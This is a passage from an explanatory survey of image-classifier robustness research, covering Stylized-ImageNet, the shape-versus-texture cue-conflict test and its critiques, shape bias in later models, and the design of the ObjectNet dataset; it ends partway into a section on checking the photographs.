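The paintings came from Painter by Numbers, a collection of 79,434 images on the data-science website Kaggle. Geirhos and colleagues skipped any painting smaller than 224 by 224 pixels, cut the largest possible square from each of the others and shrank it to that size. They drew one painting, with replacement, for each of about 1.33 million photographs, so each painting was used about 17 times on average. The procedure didn't include a human check that the object in each photograph was still recognisable.

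Geirhos and colleagues used AdaIN instead of the older iterative method partly because they judged that the iterative method would take far too long for all of ImageNet. Huang and Belongie measured about 14 seconds per 256-pixel picture for the iterative method and 0.027 seconds for AdaIN. They concede that AdaIN's pictures sometimes look slightly worse.

The other reason was to keep training and testing separate. Geirhos and colleagues had used the iterative method to make 1,280 cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. If they had made the training pictures with the same program, a network might have done well on the cue-conflict images only because it had learned that program's artefacts. The precaution was sensible but partial, because both methods match the feature statistics of a trained network.

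### Training on one set and testing on the other

Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on each set and tested them on both. The table gives top-5 accuracy on the validation pictures.

| Network | ImageNet → ImageNet | ImageNet → stylized | Stylized → stylized | Stylized → ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
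| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

(The set before each arrow is the one used for training, and the set after it is the one used for testing.)

A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs gets only 16.4% accuracy on repainted ones. One trained on repainted photographs gets 79.0% on other repainted photographs and 82.6% on ordinary ones. What a network learns from repainted photographs therefore carries over to ordinary ones much better than the other way around.

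Geirhos and colleagues started their stylized training from networks already trained on ImageNet, because this gave better results. The network that scored 82.6% had therefore seen ordinary photographs before, but that earlier training probably explains little of its score. The BagNet with 9-pixel patches started the same way, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 70.0% to 10.9%, so the stylized training must have overwritten most of what that network had learned.

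BagNets come from Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which many of the filters cover a single position instead of a three-by-three square. As a result, none of its features depends on more than a small patch of the picture, 9, 17 or 33 pixels on a side. The network computes a score for every class from each patch and then averages over all P patches:

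score(class) = (1/P) · Σ score(class, patch).

The average ignores where the patches are. As Brendel and Bethge put it, a picture of five loose wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a real bicycle.

They found that this is enough for high accuracy on ImageNet. With 17-pixel patches, a BagNet matched AlexNet. They also checked which patches had counted most. The model recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera, and it recognised book jackets by the text on them.

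A 9-pixel patch covers less than 0.2% of a 224-pixel picture, so it can show a bit of fur or bark but hardly ever a whole part of an object. A BagNet limited to such patches reaches 70.0% accuracy when trained and tested on ImageNet, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet. It should have learned to use local texture in the stylized pictures if that were still enough to identify the classes. The ResNet-50, which can combine information from across the picture, drops only from 92.9% to 79.0%, so the stylized pictures still contain enough to identify most objects. Accuracy on them also rises steadily with patch size. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the repainting removes local texture cues and forces a network to use information spread over longer distances.

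There is good evidence that texture is removed, but the second half of that conclusion needs some qualification. A BagNet with 33-pixel patches still gets 48.9% without using how the patches fit together. Patches of that size can contain an eye or part of a wheel, so a network can get about half of the pictures right from small pieces of objects. The BagNet results also can't separate the loss of texture from the loss of small contours, because either would lower the accuracy of a network limited to 9-pixel patches.

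### What else the repainting changes

AdaIN transfers colours along with textures. Huang and Belongie describe a way to keep the photograph's colours, by first adjusting the painting's colours to match them, but Geirhos and colleagues don't mention using it. A lemon in Stylized-ImageNet can therefore be blue. If a model fails to recognise it, the score doesn't show whether the changed texture or the changed colour was responsible.

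Stylization can also erase fine contours, such as whiskers or spokes. VGG-19 has shrunk the picture eightfold in each direction by the layer where AdaIN is applied, so each position represents a block of pixels and the decoder has to fill in the detail. This matters particularly for ImageNet, because some of its many dog breeds differ mainly in their coats. For these breeds, the repainted picture may no longer contain enough information to determine the label. The change is then more than the covariate shift defined earlier, in which the relation between image and label stays the same.

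Geirhos and colleagues tested people on several kinds of altered picture but not on Stylized-ImageNet, so there is no human measure of how many of its pictures are still recognisable. A ResNet-50 had the right class among its five guesses for 79.0% of them, which gives a rough lower limit.

The repainting also changes the general statistics of the pictures by adding a lot of fine, sharp detail. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that this is why their network trained on stylized images did worse on blurred pictures than one trained on ordinary photographs, although it did better on almost every other distortion they tried.

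Unusual statistics can also lower the accuracy of a network that has learned a good deal about shape. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on ordinary photographs of 20 ImageNet classes. It classified 42.0% of the stylized validation pictures correctly. They then retrained it on stylized pictures, changing only the numbers that rescale and shift each channel and leaving all the filters as they were. Accuracy rose to 68.0%, and the number of shape answers on 400 cue-conflict images rose from 63 to 130.

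So the ordinary network already had filters that could cope with many of the stylized pictures, but it gave their output too little weight. The 16.4% that Geirhos and colleagues measured reflects how well the network copes with everything the repainting changes at once, which makes it a poor guide to how much a network has learned about shape.

### Stylized pictures as training data

Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet mainly to train networks, whereas ImageNet-A and ObjectNet are meant for testing them. They wanted to know whether a ResNet-50 could learn to rely on shape if texture was no longer useful.

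Other researchers have used Stylized-ImageNet as a test. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured 7.7% top-1 and 17.0% top-5 accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-50. They raised these figures to 15.1% and 28.8% without training on any stylized pictures, by adding random colour changes, blur and noise to the training photographs and cropping them less severely. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 72.0%. *Robustmix* (2023), which presents another data augmentation method, also reports accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet.

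Stylized pictures work best as training data when mixed with ordinary ones. Geirhos and colleagues combined the two sets, doubling the number of images, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result for 45 passes. They then trained a copy of this network for another 60 passes on ImageNet alone.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | ImageNet, top-1 | Pascal VOC detection | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
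| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.18% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.59% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both together, then ImageNet | 76.72% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

In Pascal VOC, a program has to draw a box around each object in a photograph and name the object. The score is an average precision out of 100, and a box counts if it overlaps enough with the correct one. ImageNet-C error is a model's error as a percentage of AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 kinds of damage, so lower is better.

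No single network does best on every test. The one trained on ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet together has by far the lowest error on the damaged pictures of ImageNet-C, and it improved on 13 of the 15 kinds of damage without having trained on any of them. But it is about 1.5 points less accurate than the ordinary network on undamaged photographs. Extra training on ImageNet raises that accuracy slightly above the ordinary network's and gives the best detection score, but it loses more than half of the improvement on ImageNet-C.

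The gain in ImageNet accuracy is only 0.59 points, and longer training could account for some of it. The final network started from ImageNet weights and then went through two more rounds of training that the ordinary ResNet-50 didn't get. A fair comparison would give the ordinary network the same number of extra passes over plain photographs. The improvements in detection and on damaged pictures are much larger, and longer training seems less likely to explain them. On ImageNet-A, however, stylized training added just 0.13 points.

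### Whether shape explains the gain

Geirhos and colleagues attribute the robustness to the network's reliance on shape. Noise, rain and snow easily disturb an object's texture but leave its outline fairly stable, so a network that relies on outlines should cope better.

Their own results give some reason for doubt. The network trained only on stylized pictures relied on shape far more than the ordinary one, yet its ImageNet-C error was slightly higher. The comparison is a little unfair to the stylized network, because it was already 16 points less accurate on undamaged photographs.

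Mummadi and colleagues tested the explanation by separating shape from stylization. They used edge maps, black-and-white line drawings that a program extracts from photographs. An edge map keeps an object's contours and removes its texture without repainting the photograph. If relying on shape makes a network robust, training on edge maps should also make it robust.

They trained ResNet-18s on several mixtures of photographs, edge maps and styles, still with 20 classes. All the networks got about 87% of the undamaged photographs right, which makes the comparison fairer. The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict images each network classified by shape and how many by texture, along with its average accuracy on pictures with the 15 kinds of ImageNet-C damage.

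| Training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

(Except for the network in the top row, all of these also trained on ordinary photographs in a later stage.)

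Training on edge maps produced more shape answers than training on stylized photographs, but the network was slightly less robust than one trained only on photographs. The blend of stylized edge maps and photographs produced the best accuracy but relatively few shape answers. All four networks trained on stylized pictures did better than the two that weren't.

Mummadi and colleagues judge shape bias here mainly by the number of shape answers, but the usual measure is the share of shape answers among all shape and texture answers. By that measure, the network trained on stylized photographs has the strongest shape bias, at 94%, and the edge-map network has 75%. Their conclusion still holds, because edge maps raise this share from 22% to 75% without any gain in robustness, and the most robust network has only 63%.

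Edge maps could also have failed because they counted for little in the later stage of training. In that stage, Mummadi and colleagues gave errors on edge maps a hundredth of the weight of errors on photographs, because edge maps otherwise reduced accuracy on photographs. Stylized photographs had full weight. But stylized edge maps had the same low weight as plain ones and still brought accuracy to 71.8%, so the low weight can't be the whole explanation.

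The main pattern also held in experiments with 200 classes, and with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles from paintings.

Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylization is a strong form of data augmentation. A network that sees the same objects in many different appearances has to find features that persist across them, whether or not those features involve shape. In their view, a stronger shape bias is mostly a by-product. They also suspect that the altered pictures must stay fairly close to natural ones, because their blend worked worse when it contained very little or very much of the photograph.

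Later papers mostly agree. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) treats the claim that more shape bias causes more robustness as an unproven hypothesis. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) also accepts that stylization may help independently of shape. It adds that neither kind of bias reliably predicts how well a model performs on new data, citing *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024).

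Attempts to encourage shape bias without stylization have had little effect so far. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) tried two such methods on CIFAR-10-C, a counterpart of ImageNet-C with much smaller pictures, and gained 0.3 and 0.8 points. These are small experiments with one kind of network, so they are weaker evidence than those of Mummadi and colleagues.

Two studies of stylization fit the augmentation account better. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) deals with networks that label every part of a picture. A convolutional network trained with one style per picture was about as robust as one trained without stylization. Dividing each picture into regions with different styles made it much more robust, up to about 16 regions. The variety of styles seems to matter, although more variety might also make texture less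 useful and so push the network towards shape.

Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) applied style transfer to computer-generated training pictures in *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*. Stylizing the pictures made them less like real ones, as measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance, but networks trained with them became more robust, reaching 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C. This supports the view that stylization is useful augmentation, but it fits less well with the idea that the pictures have to stay close to natural ones.

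The evidence is fairly strong, then, that stylization helps with damaged pictures mainly by adding variety. Mummadi and colleagues did not test the gain in object detection. Geirhos and colleagues argue that shape should help detection because the box around an object follows its outline. But their network trained only on stylized pictures scored 70.6 on Pascal VOC, no better than the ordinary network, so a strong shape bias doesn't seem to be enough for detection either.

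## The cue-conflict test and the dispute over texture bias

Geirhos and colleagues made a set of cue-conflict images, much smaller than Stylized-ImageNet, to test whether a classifier relies on shape or texture. In each image, shape and texture point to different classes, so the classifier's answer shows which one it used. Stylized-ImageNet can't show this directly, because its textures don't belong to any class. Their best-known example is a cat with elephant skin. An ordinary ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and none of its top three answers was a kind of cat.

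The researchers had first tried silhouettes and line drawings, which remove the texture. People recognised these far better than networks did. But networks tend to do badly on any picture that looks very different from their training photographs, so the result didn't prove that the networks needed texture. Cue-conflict images look more like ordinary photographs and contain evidence for two classes.

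### Making the images

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday classes such as airplane, bear, bottle, cat, clock and knife. They also collected 48 texture pictures, three per class. The animal textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. Bottles have no such surface, so the bottle textures were pictures filled with many bottles.

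The cue-conflict test used only source pictures that four networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) all classified correctly. Otherwise, a network might have failed to classify an image by its texture only because it could not recognise that texture.

They then used the iterative style-transfer method to combine the pictures. Pairing 16 shape classes with 16 texture classes gives 256 combinations, and they made five images for each, or 1,280 in total. In 80 of these, the shape and texture come from the same class, so there is no conflict. They excluded these from the analysis, leaving 1,200.

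### The human trials

The paper reports 48,560 trials with 97 people across nine experiments. Only ten of those people took part in the main cue-conflict experiment, and each viewed all 1,280 images. Two more groups of ten saw the same images with different instructions.

In each trial, the participant looked at a small square for 300 milliseconds, then saw the picture, followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise. The noise was meant to interrupt further processing in the brain and make the comparison with a network fairer. The participant then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, one for each class. Participants received neutral instructions and were told that there was no right or wrong answer.

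The main text gives the picture's display time as 300 milliseconds, while the appendix gives it as 200. The appendix is probably right, because its times for the four stages of a trial add up to the 2.2 seconds it lists for the whole trial, and 1,280 trials of that length take 47 minutes, which matches the length it lists for the experiment.

The networks classified the same images. Geirhos and colleagues converted their answers from the 1,000 ImageNet classes to the test's 16 categories. For example, "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

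### Shape bias

The result of the test is a single number, the shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Suppose a network gives the shape class for 180 of the 1,200 images and the texture class for 420. Its shape bias is 180 / (180 + 420) = 30%. The other 600 answers match neither class and are excluded. A much worse network with 18 shape answers and 42 texture answers would also have a shape bias of 30%, even though 95% of its answers matched neither class.

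| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 81% |

When people chose one of the two classes, they nearly always chose the shape, while the four ordinary networks chose the texture more often than not. A ResNet-50 trained on stylized pictures came much closer to people's preference for shape.

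Geirhos and colleagues also checked whether people had misunderstood the task. The group told to go by shape answered almost exactly like the group with neutral instructions. The group told to ignore shape and click on the texture still gave many shape answers, so people seem to find it very hard to disregard an object's outline, though they may instead have been unable to identify many of the textures.

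In another control, 32 people saw silhouettes filled with a texture on a white background. They again favoured shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker than before. Geirhos and colleagues consider these pictures hard to interpret because shape and texture are less distinct in them. The weaker bias is still relevant to a later objection, because these pictures have no texture in the background.

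### Where the bias comes from

Texture bias could come from the design of convolutional networks, whose filters each cover only a small area, or from the photographs and methods used to train them. Geirhos and colleagues favoured the second explanation because the same ResNet-50 design could also learn a strong shape bias. They wrote that texture bias was "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data".

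Hermann and colleagues tested this more directly by training networks from scratch to name either the shape or the texture in pictures that contained both. One of their sets used Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form a different large letter. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. Convolutional networks can therefore learn shape quite easily when the labels require it.

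Random cropping, a standard step in training, is one cause of texture bias. The program cuts out a random part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of it, and enlarges it to full size. A small crop often contains an animal's fur but not its outline. When Hermann and colleagues always cropped around the centre instead, a ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, though its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

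They then combined several changes to the training photographs. In the table, each row adds one change to those above it.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet, top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Random colour changes | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
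| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Colour changes, blur and noise used more often | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The share of shape answers more than tripled, while the combined share of shape and texture answers stayed at about 60%. The higher shape bias therefore reflects an increase in shape answers, not just a drop in texture answers. The first two changes did not reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs, but the later ones reduced it by several points.

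Changing the network's design mattered less. Replacing all the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention, the mechanism used in transformers, left the shape bias about the same (20.2%, compared with 23.2%). Three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored between 14.9% and 36.7%.

Hermann and colleagues also looked for shape information inside ordinary networks. They kept the trained layers fixed and trained a simple classifier to identify the shape class of a cue-conflict image from the outputs of the last convolutional layer. It was correct for 66.2% of images with ResNet-50 and 77.9% with AlexNet. Both networks therefore contained a good deal of shape information that their final classifications didn't reflect.

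AlexNet's shape bias was only 28.2% in this study, compared with the 42.9% that Geirhos and colleagues measured. The two groups used separately trained versions of the network, so a difference of 10 or 15 points between models from different papers may not mean much.

### Objections to the images and the icons

Burgert and colleagues accept that ordinary networks give texture answers on these pictures, but dispute the conclusion that the networks rely on texture. They find three faults in the test.

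Their first objection is that style transfer carries over colour and pieces of contour along with texture. An image with a "chair texture" may therefore include recognisable parts of chairs, and a network that answers "chair" could be using the shape of those parts. The bottle textures have the same problem because they are pictures of whole bottles.

The texture also fills the background. In a picture of an airplane with a clock texture, bits of clock appear all over the sky. A convolutional network adds up evidence from the whole picture, so covering a larger area gives the texture class an advantage.

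Some experimental evidence supports this objection. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes a version of the test with the texture removed from the background. This change raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylized pictures raised scores on the standard test. It should have made little difference if the test measured only how well a network represents shape. The weaker texture bias with filled silhouettes is also consistent with the objection, although those pictures differ from the usual ones in other ways.

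The final objection is that the human trials may have encouraged people to match outlines, because they answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects. The trials with texture instructions don't rule this out, because they used the same icons. Burgert and colleagues used written class names in their trials, but their pictures contained no conflicting cues, so the effect of the icons remains unknown.

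Icons may not be the main reason for the high human score. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between their answers for the cue-conflict images was 0.73 on shapes but only 0.29 on textures. People had recognised nearly all the original texture pictures in the earlier trials, so style transfer must have made many of the textures hard to identify.

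A person who can't identify the texture can only give a shape answer or an answer that doesn't count, so the 95.9% is partly a result of how the images were made. People probably do favour shape, since they also did so with the filled silhouettes, but the exact figure is a poor target for a network.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with a different kind of test. They took ordinary photographs, weakened one cue in each and measured how much accuracy was left:

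retained accuracy = accuracy on altered pictures / accuracy on original pictures.

To weaken shape, they cut each picture into a grid of squares and shuffled them. A three-by-three grid breaks up the object's overall form but leaves large parts intact, which they call the loss of global shape. A six-by-six grid also breaks up most of the parts, which they call the loss of local shape. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale.

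The test used 800 ImageNet photographs in the same 16 classes. Twenty people saw the photographs for 200 milliseconds each and could also click "not clear".

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
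| ConvNeXtV2, a recent convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| Swin, another vision transformer | 92% | 71% | 91% | 94% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on captioned images | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

(These are shares of retained accuracy, not shape-bias scores.)

An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. Modern training more than doubled the 28% figure without changing the network's basic design, so the dependence on local shape isn't inherent either.

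The drop to 28% is good evidence that an ordinary ResNet-50 uses larger structures as well as texture. Shuffling leaves the texture inside each square untouched, so it should hardly affect a network that relied on texture alone. The BagNets described earlier reached high accuracy on ImageNet from small patches, but they were built to use them, so their success doesn't show that an ordinary ResNet-50 relies on patches alone.

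The comparison between 28% and 80% is less convincing, because the two alterations weren't equally strong. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue remained, using the sharpness of fine detail for texture and the match between edges for shape. The smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, and the six-by-six shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network could therefore seem to depend less on texture because the filter removed less of it. The result for shape also depends on the strength of the shuffle, since the coarse shuffle left the ResNet-50 with 83% of its accuracy. But a stronger blur, which left only 35% of the texture, gave broadly similar results, so the difference in strength probably isn't the whole explanation.

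The choice of photographs may also have made the network look less dependent on texture. Most of the 800 were those a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Such pictures often contain several good cues, so losing one lowers accuracy less. In a separate analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, retained accuracy averaged 62% without texture and 24% without local shape. Texture mattered more in that analysis than it did for the 800 photographs, but 88% of the classes still depended more on local shape than on texture.

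A third problem is that the scoring rule counted a network's answer only if its probability was above 50%, which penalises correct answers given with low confidence. When Burgert and colleagues accepted the most probable class instead, the ResNet-50's score rose from 28% to 36%, but the loss was still very large.

They admit that they could only weaken each cue and that no filter separates shape from texture completely. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the squares, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Some modern training methods blank out parts of pictures, which may give networks an advantage on shuffled ones. People kept 76% of their accuracy despite the artificial edges, so the edges don't make the pictures unrecognisable, but networks may be more sensitive to them.

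These results are strong evidence against the idea that convolutional networks are texture-biased by nature. That was a common reading of the original paper, but neither Geirhos and colleagues nor Hermann and colleagues had claimed this. The results don't overturn the finding that an ordinary ResNet-50 mostly classifies by texture when shape and texture indicate different classes. A network may need local shape to recognise an ordinary cat, whose fur and outline agree, and still output "elephant" when elephant skin fills the picture.

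The features a network relies on also depend on its task. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50s trained on aerial and satellite pictures lost much more accuracy without texture than those trained on everyday photographs. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour.

### What the ratio hides

Kim and colleagues object to the shape-bias formula. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that recognises 80% and 20%. A rise in shape bias may therefore mean only that a network has become worse at recognising textures.

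They give the example of networks whose internal numbers were rounded to save memory. As the rounding became coarser, accuracy on ImageNet fell but shape bias rose. It seems unlikely that the less accurate networks had become more like people.

The score also depends on which answers a network may give. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose among all their classes, the networks named the correct shape for 4% of the cue-conflict images and the correct texture for 21%, on average. When the choice was limited to a preselected set of classes, the figures were 20% and 30%. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 16% with all classes and 40% with the preselected set, so the choice of which classes to allow can account for a large part of the score. In both cases, at least half of the answers match neither cue.

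Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS from 6,000 images in 20 classes. Ten of the classes have a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. Each test picture presents one cue in as pure a form as possible. The score depends on how high the correct class ranks among all the network's answers:

sensitivity = (1/N) · Σ 1/rank.

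The score is 1 divided by the rank of the correct class, so a correct class in second place counts as 1/2. Calculating this separately for shape and texture shows whether a network is good at both, which a ratio doesn't show. By this measure, an ordinary ResNet-50 has almost no preference, with 49% for texture, compared with 77% on the cue-conflict images.

People agree much more on what these pictures show, and the separate scores are a clear improvement. But the new test measures how well a network recognises each cue alone, so unlike the original test, it can't show which cue determines the answer when both are present. The balance between the two scores depends on which 20 classes Kim and colleagues chose. They validated the test partly by checking that training methods meant to encourage the use of shape raised the shape score, which assumes that those methods work as intended.

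### Shape bias in later models

Many newer models have a higher shape bias than the networks of 2018. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) measured 624 ImageNet models and found one, a large EfficientNet, with a shape bias above 60%, although its developers had not tried to increase it.

Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model. They showed each model the cue-conflict images and asked it to choose among the 16 classes. Shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. When they asked for a short description instead, most models scored between 54.1% and 73.2%, but a few scored lower, down to 38.2%. The models date from 2023 and early 2024 and include GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, so these figures may not hold for current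 systems.

Most of this shape bias seems to come from the image network. CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer that many of these models use to process pictures, has a shape bias of about 60% by itself. Gavrikov and colleagues compared the shape bias of eleven vision-language models with that of each model's image network. The difference was statistically significant in only four cases, and in two of those the full model had the lower shape bias.

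The prompt can change the result, however. By varying it, Gavrikov and colleagues moved the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 49% and 72%, with little effect on how often its answer matched either the shape or the texture. They generally found it easier to steer models towards texture than towards shape.

It isn't clear why CLIP has a higher shape bias than an ordinary ResNet-50, because the two differ in design, in the amount of training data and in whether they learn from captions. More data alone doesn't seem to be enough. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* includes a ResNet-50 trained on an extra 100 million unlabelled images, whose shape bias was 21%, the same as an ordinary one's. Captions may matter more. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language guidance when training image networks moved their answers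 towards shape, though it used a modified set of very small pictures.

The way researchers query a model can also affect the result. Kim and colleagues trained a simple ImageNet classifier on top of three models from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. On the cue-conflict images, only one differed significantly from an even split between shape and texture. Some papers also summarise the results differently. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the median of the shape biases for each class, which may differ from the shape bias across all images.

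### Whether shape bias predicts accuracy and robustness

Studies of how shape bias relates to ordinary ImageNet accuracy seem to contradict each other. Among the 624 models in *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*, those with a higher shape bias tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.45 (1 would be a perfect relation). But among the 48 models in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, accuracy fell steadily as shape bias rose.

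The first group of models included many designs, while the second group were all ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. Better designs may improve shape recognition along with everything else. Within one design, the usual ways of raising shape bias make texture less useful, and texture helps on ordinary photographs. Kim and colleagues found both patterns on the cue-conflict images, depending on whether they varied the design or the training. Neither pattern shows that shape bias itself makes a model more or less accurate.

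The link between shape bias and robustness is no more reliable. In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, models with a higher shape bias usually did better on pictures in unfamiliar styles but worse on noisy ones. This is another reason to doubt that relying on shape protects a network against noise.

The results on ImageNet-A are even less favourable to shape bias. Among the 48 ResNet-50s, only strongly texture-biased models improved much on it. The best had a shape bias of 17%, although the most texture-biased model, at 13%, did clearly worse. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* suggests that the misleading cues in ImageNet-A may involve shape more than texture.

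A simpler possible explanation is that methods that raise a ResNet-50's shape bias usually lower its ordinary accuracy. That alone would keep the model below the bend that Taori and colleagues found, and models below the bend score close to chance on ImageNet-A.

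## ObjectNet: photographs taken to instructions in people's homes

Unlike Stylized-ImageNet, ObjectNet leaves the objects as they are. Barbu and colleagues paid almost 6,000 Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects at home, and a program randomly chose the room, the object's rotation and the viewpoint for each picture.

They call these three settings controls, after the scientific practice of fixing or randomising anything else that could explain a result. A kitchen background usually helps a model recognise a plate, but not if the program assigns plates to bedrooms just as often.

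### From assignment to photograph

A worker starts with a list of ten object names and either chooses an object in the house to photograph, such as a chair, or requests ten other names. The worker then scans a QR code to continue on a phone, where an app shows a description of the object in one to four words, and the worker confirms whether they have something that fits.

The app doesn't show workers a picture of a chair, because they might then look for a similar one. Barbu and colleagues made an exception for forks and spoons, which the app shows as rough sketches because people disagreed so much about how to label the sides.

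For everything else, the app shows a plain rectangular box with labels on the sides that matter, which for a chair are the front and the top. An object that looks the same all the way round gets only one label, and a ball-shaped one gets none. The box starts in a common pose, with the chair's front towards the viewer and its top up, and then turns to a pose the program has picked at random. A second animation shows where to hold the phone. In about a third of the trials, workers also saw a 3D car turned the same way, as an extra hint.

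The worker takes the chair to the assigned room and turns it to line up with the box, which the app now draws over the camera picture. Barbu and colleagues found this overlay essential, because people couldn't reliably remember a rotation. They gave no advice on how to balance an object at an odd angle, so some workers held their objects and others propped them up. After taking the picture, the worker confirms that it shows the right object and isn't too blurry.

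| Control | Options |
|---|---|
| Background | Kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom |
| Viewpoint | From above, from the side or at 45 degrees |
| Rotation | 50 directions spread over a sphere |

These options allow 4 × 3 × 50 = 600 combinations. ObjectNet has about 160 photographs per class, so a typical class lacks at least 440 of them. The random draw only keeps a class from favouring particular combinations.

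The photographs also follow the instructions only roughly. Workers posed objects to within about 20 degrees of the requested angle, depending on the axis. Some objects are harder to turn than others, and Barbu and colleagues concede that the poses still depend partly on the class. Some classes tend to have particular colours, and workers held some kinds of object more often than others. The app named a room but not where in it to put the object, and gave no instructions about clutter.

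### Choosing the objects

Barbu and colleagues began with a list of 420 common household objects. They dropped 55 as unsuitable and another 52, such as golf clubs, as too rare, which left 313. They give these reasons for the 55:

- hard to move, such as beds (16 classes)
- confusing to workers, such as armbands (10)
- unsafe, such as fire alarms (8)
- a threat to privacy, such as people (5)
- alive and easily harmed, such as plants (2)

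The numbers add up to only 41. Barbu and colleagues say this is because some classes had several faults, but that would make the total larger than 55, so there must have been other reasons as well.

The program offered workers each object in inverse proportion to how common it was, because workers choosing for themselves would mostly have photographed mugs and pens. If workers had a mug ten times as often as a French press, for example, the program would offer the French press ten times as often. The finished classes are fairly even in size, averaging 160 photographs with a standard deviation of 44.

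The selection of objects still limits what ObjectNet can test. It contains no animals, outdoor scenes or vehicles larger than a bicycle, whereas animals make up a large part of ImageNet and ImageNet-A. A low score on ObjectNet is therefore evidence that a model is poor at recognizing household objects in unusual positions, but the result may not apply to animals or large vehicles.

### Checking the photographs

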